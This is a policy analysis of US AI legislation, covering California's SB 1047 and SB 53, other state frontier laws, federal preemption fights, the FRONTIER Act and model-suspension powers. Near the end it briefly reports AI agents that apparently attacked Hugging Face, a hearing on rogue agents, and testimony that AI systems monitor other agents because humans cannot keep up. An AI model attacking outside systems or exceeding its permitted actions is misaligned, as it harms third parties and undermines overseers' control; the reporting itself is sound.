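Records of AI incidents could show whether near misses are common. For example, investigators could check whether the faults behind each year's 20 most serious incidents had already caused smaller accidents. If 15 of the 20 had such a history, a penalty for small accidents would probably help prevent large ones. If only two did, governments would have more reason to rely on fees, licences or limits on development. The state frontier laws would not supply these records, because they leave out most small accidents.

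Researchers could also ask several independent teams to estimate the catastrophic risk from the same model. Courts could work with estimates that differed by a factor of three. If the estimates differed by a factor of 1,000, the award in the example above could be $1 billion or $1 trillion, and a developer would learn little from it about how much to spend on safety.

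## How far the agreement survives when bills are written

A bill has to specify who must disclose what, who pays for which harm, and whether states may demand more. People who support disclosure and liability in general can disagree about each of these. American legislators writing bills on frontier models have mostly kept the disclosure rules and left liability out.

### Agreement among researchers, experts and lobbyists

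*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. The ethics papers mostly concern harms such as bias, while the safety papers mostly concern the risks of more capable systems. Researchers in both fields worry about a lack of transparency and weak governance, but they mean different things by those terms. Ethics researchers trace training data to hold companies accountable for it, while safety researchers want to know how the data affects what a model can do. Ethics papers mainly discuss governance as a way to assign liability, and safety papers discuss it as a way to keep systems robust and reliable.

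AI safety and AI ethics researchers rarely discuss any of this with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field, and 95.4% hardly engaged with it. Only 59 papers took the other side's arguments seriously and tried to build common ground. Of these, 13 of the 38 safety papers and one of the 21 ethics papers discussed matters such as audits and incident reports. The scores are rough, since the researchers' own ratings initially matched the model's only moderately well.

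In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts who should deal with 24 risks, from discrimination to dangerous capabilities. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts typically gave governments and developers of general-purpose models a 4 or 5 for responsibility on nearly every risk. Members of the public affected by AI got a 2 or 3.

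This agreement is stronger than the camps' public quarrels suggest, and it fits well with making developers pay for harm. But Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of ability, obligation and causal influence, not as a legal duty to pay. The experts did not rate any policies, so one who gave developers a 5 might want strict liability, a licensing requirement or only a published safety plan.

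In early 2025 the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan and received 10,068 comments. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, sorted them with a language model and read 45 closely. IBM and Google supported documentation such as model cards, but IBM preferred voluntary impact assessments to compulsory third-party audits. The investment firm True Ventures opposed "onerous liability regimes" that would make developers pay for downstream harm. Civil rights groups wanted compulsory bias audits and legal redress. The other main dispute was over state laws, which most of the industry wanted Congress to override.

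Carvão and colleagues call the agreement between industry and civil society "limited and mostly rhetorical". The comments came from people and organisations that chose to submit them, so they are better evidence of what lobbyists want than of what the public thinks.

### What polls ask

Large majorities favour AI rules in polls, but few polls cover the duties in actual bills. Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults in spring 2025 for a think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project. Given the choice, 80% preferred to keep rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, rather than develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules, and 72% said independent experts should test AI systems for safety.

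Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults that June how important it was to be able to tell whether pictures, videos or text came from AI or from people, and 76% said it was extremely or very important. This shows support for labeling AI content, which the state frontier laws don't require.

The wording of a poll question can reverse the result, as two 2024 polls on California's SB 1047 showed. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, reported that about six in ten California voters supported the bill. In a poll commissioned by the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, respondents read that it would create a new regulator, could cost small startups tens of millions of dollars in fines and might drive jobs out of the state. In that poll, 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it.

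The Illinois poll on exempting AI companies from liability also left out part of the bargain. Even if a large majority supports "holding companies liable," a legislator can't tell from that whether people want negligence or strict liability, and most respondents have probably never had to choose between them.

### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

SB 1047 combined transparency and liability in one bill. Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train would have had to publish a safety plan, hire an auditor every year, report incidents within 72 hours and be able to shut a model down. They would also have had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

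If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or threatened public safety, the Attorney General could have sued for damages and a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $10 million if that cost was $100 million. A court deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care could have considered the quality of its safety plan and how faithfully the developer had followed it. A vague plan would therefore have been a legal risk, whereas under SB 53 it is often the safest choice.

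The AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill, as did Elon Musk. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, and the legislature removed a proposed state agency and most of the Attorney General's power to sue before harm occurred. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which also defines frontier models by computing power, so that objection can't fully explain the veto. The bills differed more in what they required. SB 53 kept the published plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection,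 but dropped the duty of reasonable care, the audits and the shutdown capability.

SB 53, the narrower bill, attracted more support. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed, and legislators could cite the expert report that Newsom had commissioned after the veto. The Chamber of Commerce still opposed it, even though it was a disclosure law.

### New York, Illinois, Colorado and Utah

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated, dropped the prohibition and cut the fines by 90%. Illinois then restored SB 1047's annual audit, but none of the three states has restored its duty of reasonable care.

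Colorado did something similar with a law on present harms. Its 2024 AI Act required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring. xAI and the US Justice Department sued, but the state rewrote the law before any court ruled. In May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notices to the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

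Utah's HB 286, a disclosure bill from the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, much as California does. It also called for child protection plans for popular chatbots. A House committee approved it without dissent. The Trump administration then wrote to the Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate, and Fiefia plans to try again in 2027.

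### A national standard in exchange for state power

The White House's objection to state rules is part of a longer campaign for preemption, which means having federal law override state law. The Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws by 99 to 1 in July 2025. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

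Technology companies say they can't sensibly follow fifty different sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. But the three state frontier laws are so similar that complying with all of them is not much harder than complying with one. The companies' argument is stronger for rules on AI products, which differ more between states.

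In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that combined preemption with duties stricter than those of any state. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and hire federally licensed auditors to check them twice a year. Unlike Illinois's auditors, they would judge whether a framework was adequate. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. In return, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years, although they could still regulate how people use them.

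Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reports that the draft would have replaced the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois and overridden California's disclosure law on training data. People concerned with present harms would have lost that disclosure law, even though the draft gave audits to people who fear catastrophe.

Few of the groups that responded supported the whole bargain. Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said it would turn the "current floor" on state legislation into "a federal ceiling". The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised its attention to catastrophic risk but opposed preemption. NetChoice, which represents technology companies, generally supported the effort but objected to an "aggressive auditing regime" and to data sharing that might expose trade secrets. Fiefia and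 202 other state lawmakers, from 42 states, signed a letter opposing the three-year freeze.

How much a three-year delay matters depends on how fast AI develops. If Congress passed such a law in mid-2027, states could not add duties for developers until mid-2030. By Kokotajlo's forecast, that could be too late. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual change, so for them the delay would matter less. People with opposed forecasts can therefore agree on a disclosure rule much more easily than on whether to accept a three-year limit on state laws in exchange for it.

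### Federal power to stop a model

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026, with equal numbers of Republican and Democratic sponsors. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes rules that become stricter as developers get larger. The bill uses the same computing threshold as the state laws, but only the very largest developers must hire licensed auditors. An official in the Commerce Department would write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so companies could no longer decide entirely for themselves what to promise.

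The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order against a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The order could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or use inside the company. State officials have no such power under the frontier laws.

Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would come closer to SB 1047. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would give developers a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The senators had not published a text by mid-September, so it was unclear whether victims could sue over a breach of this duty or only the government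 could enforce it.

Anthropic has circulated its own proposal, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The bill would let only a judge suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request, and would explicitly forbid other agencies to do so. In June, the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

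| | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could stop a model | Commerce Secretary | Federal government; the company could appeal to a court | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| When | Imminent catastrophic risk | The government judges the model unsafe | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from specified causes |
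| Outside checks | Licensed auditors for the largest developers | Senators disagree over who should run tests | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay |
| State laws | Bars new state duties for developers in three areas | Overrides state AI laws | Overrides some, including California's |

The FRONTIER Act would restrict the states in three areas: risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. States would keep their generally applicable laws, which should include negligence and most product liability. The bill would therefore restrict the states on disclosure, where the camps agree most, and leave liability largely as it is.

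### The White House Accord and the September hearing

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord overlaps with the Illinois law, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding".

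A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents the next day. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, said companies could simply stop being "morally bound". Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the hearing, wanted AI developers to face the same product liability as other manufacturers. Chris Painter, the president of METR, asked companies and the government to tell the public more about what frontier models can do, how well safeguards work and when agents misbehave.

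Painter and Hawley addressed different parts of the problem. Painter told the senators that agents often do too much, too quickly, for people to supervise them closely, so companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Outsiders can learn from failures of that monitoring only if someone reports them. Hawley wanted companies to pay when such failures hurt people.

Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that several senators supported more public reporting but that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. Hawley wants a new federal law, while his party's leaders in the Trump administration treat existing liability as a reason not to write new rules.

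### Prospects after the midterm elections

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House in November and will have 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. In an exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two, so some of these voters may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than frontier models. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres.

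The election weakened the case for a federal ceiling. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act with what she calls "floor preemption", under which federal law would override only less protective state laws. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

A federal floor would raise a difficulty of its own, because someone would have to decide whether a state's law was more protective than the federal one. This is easy for incident reports, where Illinois's 72-hour deadline is clearly stricter than the 15 days in the June draft. It would be harder if New York required annual audits by auditors it had accredited, while federal law required two audits a year by federally licensed ones. New York's audits would be less frequent but might be more independent.

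If every member voted, overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even with every Democrat in favour, that would require 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argues that this favours light-touch regulation. A light-touch compromise might give Democrats a disclosure law and Trump the national standard he asked for in March.

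A compromise does not look close. At a panel on 1 December, Fiefia doubted Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months. Alan Butler of EPIC expected no such law within a year, and Matt Schruers of CCIA expected some progress but questioned how comprehensive it would be. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that the panelists also disagreed about what a federal law should do. Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections, while Schruers wanted a single standard for all 50 states.

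### Whether modest laws lead to stronger ones

People who support weak disclosure laws as a first step expect them to give officials experience, create a market for auditors and bring together groups that can later pass something stronger. Critics expect the weak laws to take the place of strong ones, because legislators may lose interest and companies can argue that a law already covers the problem.

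State AI laws got stronger between 2025 and 2026. California began with self-reported plans, New York shortened the deadline for incident reports, and Illinois added audits. The FRONTIER Act would add minimum standards and emergency orders. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the US House in November and wants federal safety standards with independent verification and fines.

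The trend looks weaker if it is measured from 2024. California's legislature passed SB 1047 that year, before any of these laws existed, and the bill included audits and a duty of reasonable care. Illinois has only partly returned to those requirements. Supporters of SB 53 can answer that SB 1047 never became law, and that Newsom would probably have vetoed a similar bill in 2025. In that case SB 53 did not displace a stronger law, though there is no way to test whether he would have vetoed one.

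The incidents of 2026 also complicate the comparison. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Their June draft already included audit provisions, so the attack can't explain those. But much of the pressure came after the attack, including the September hearing and the bills on agent liability, and it might have come without any state law. State laws may have sped up Congress's response by giving it definitions and duties to copy.

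The best evidence that modest laws can replace stronger ones comes from preemption. Illinois could improve on California's law because no federal law stopped it. If Congress had passed the original FRONTIER Act in 2025, its ban on new state duties in three areas would have blocked Illinois's audit requirement. The June draft posed a further risk for its supporters because the federal centre meant to license the auditors would have lost its authority after three years. If Congress did not renew that authority, states could legislate again but would have lost three years of experience.

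So far, the threat of preemption has also united people who want different state laws. Safety groups such as ARI have opposed a federal ceiling, as have a civil liberties group and state lawmakers from both parties. This is some evidence that modest laws create alliances, since the people who passed them now have something to defend. But allies who agree on protecting state laws may not agree on stronger ones, and they could split if Congress offered one of them a good enough deal.

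### What each view predicts for the next Congress

If modest laws lead to stronger ones, we should see Democrats keep the audits and emergency orders when they rewrite the FRONTIER Act, and the floor should survive negotiations with Republicans. We should also see members who voted for disclosure support a liability bill, such as Hawley and Murphy's bill on AI agents or Trahan's CLAIM Act, and states continue to add duties. New York's audit bill and the return of Fiefia's bill in Utah will be early tests. The Utah bill is the more important test because a Republican legislature would have to defy a Republican White House to pass it.

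If modest laws replace stronger ones, the federal minimum standard would likely become a maximum again in exchange for Trump's signature. Congress would probably keep the requirements for published frameworks and incident reports, weaken the audits and leave the liability bills in committee. Companies would cite the new law when opposing state bills, and legislators would move on to other subjects.

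Congress may well pass nothing before the next election, leaving the question unsettled nationally. States would remain free to experiment, and Illinois's first audits would begin in 2028. The case for starting with modest laws would be much stronger if those audits found serious failures and other states responded by requiring audits or restoring a duty of care. If the auditors found failures and no legislature acted, it would be hard to argue that legislators had only been waiting for more disclosure.
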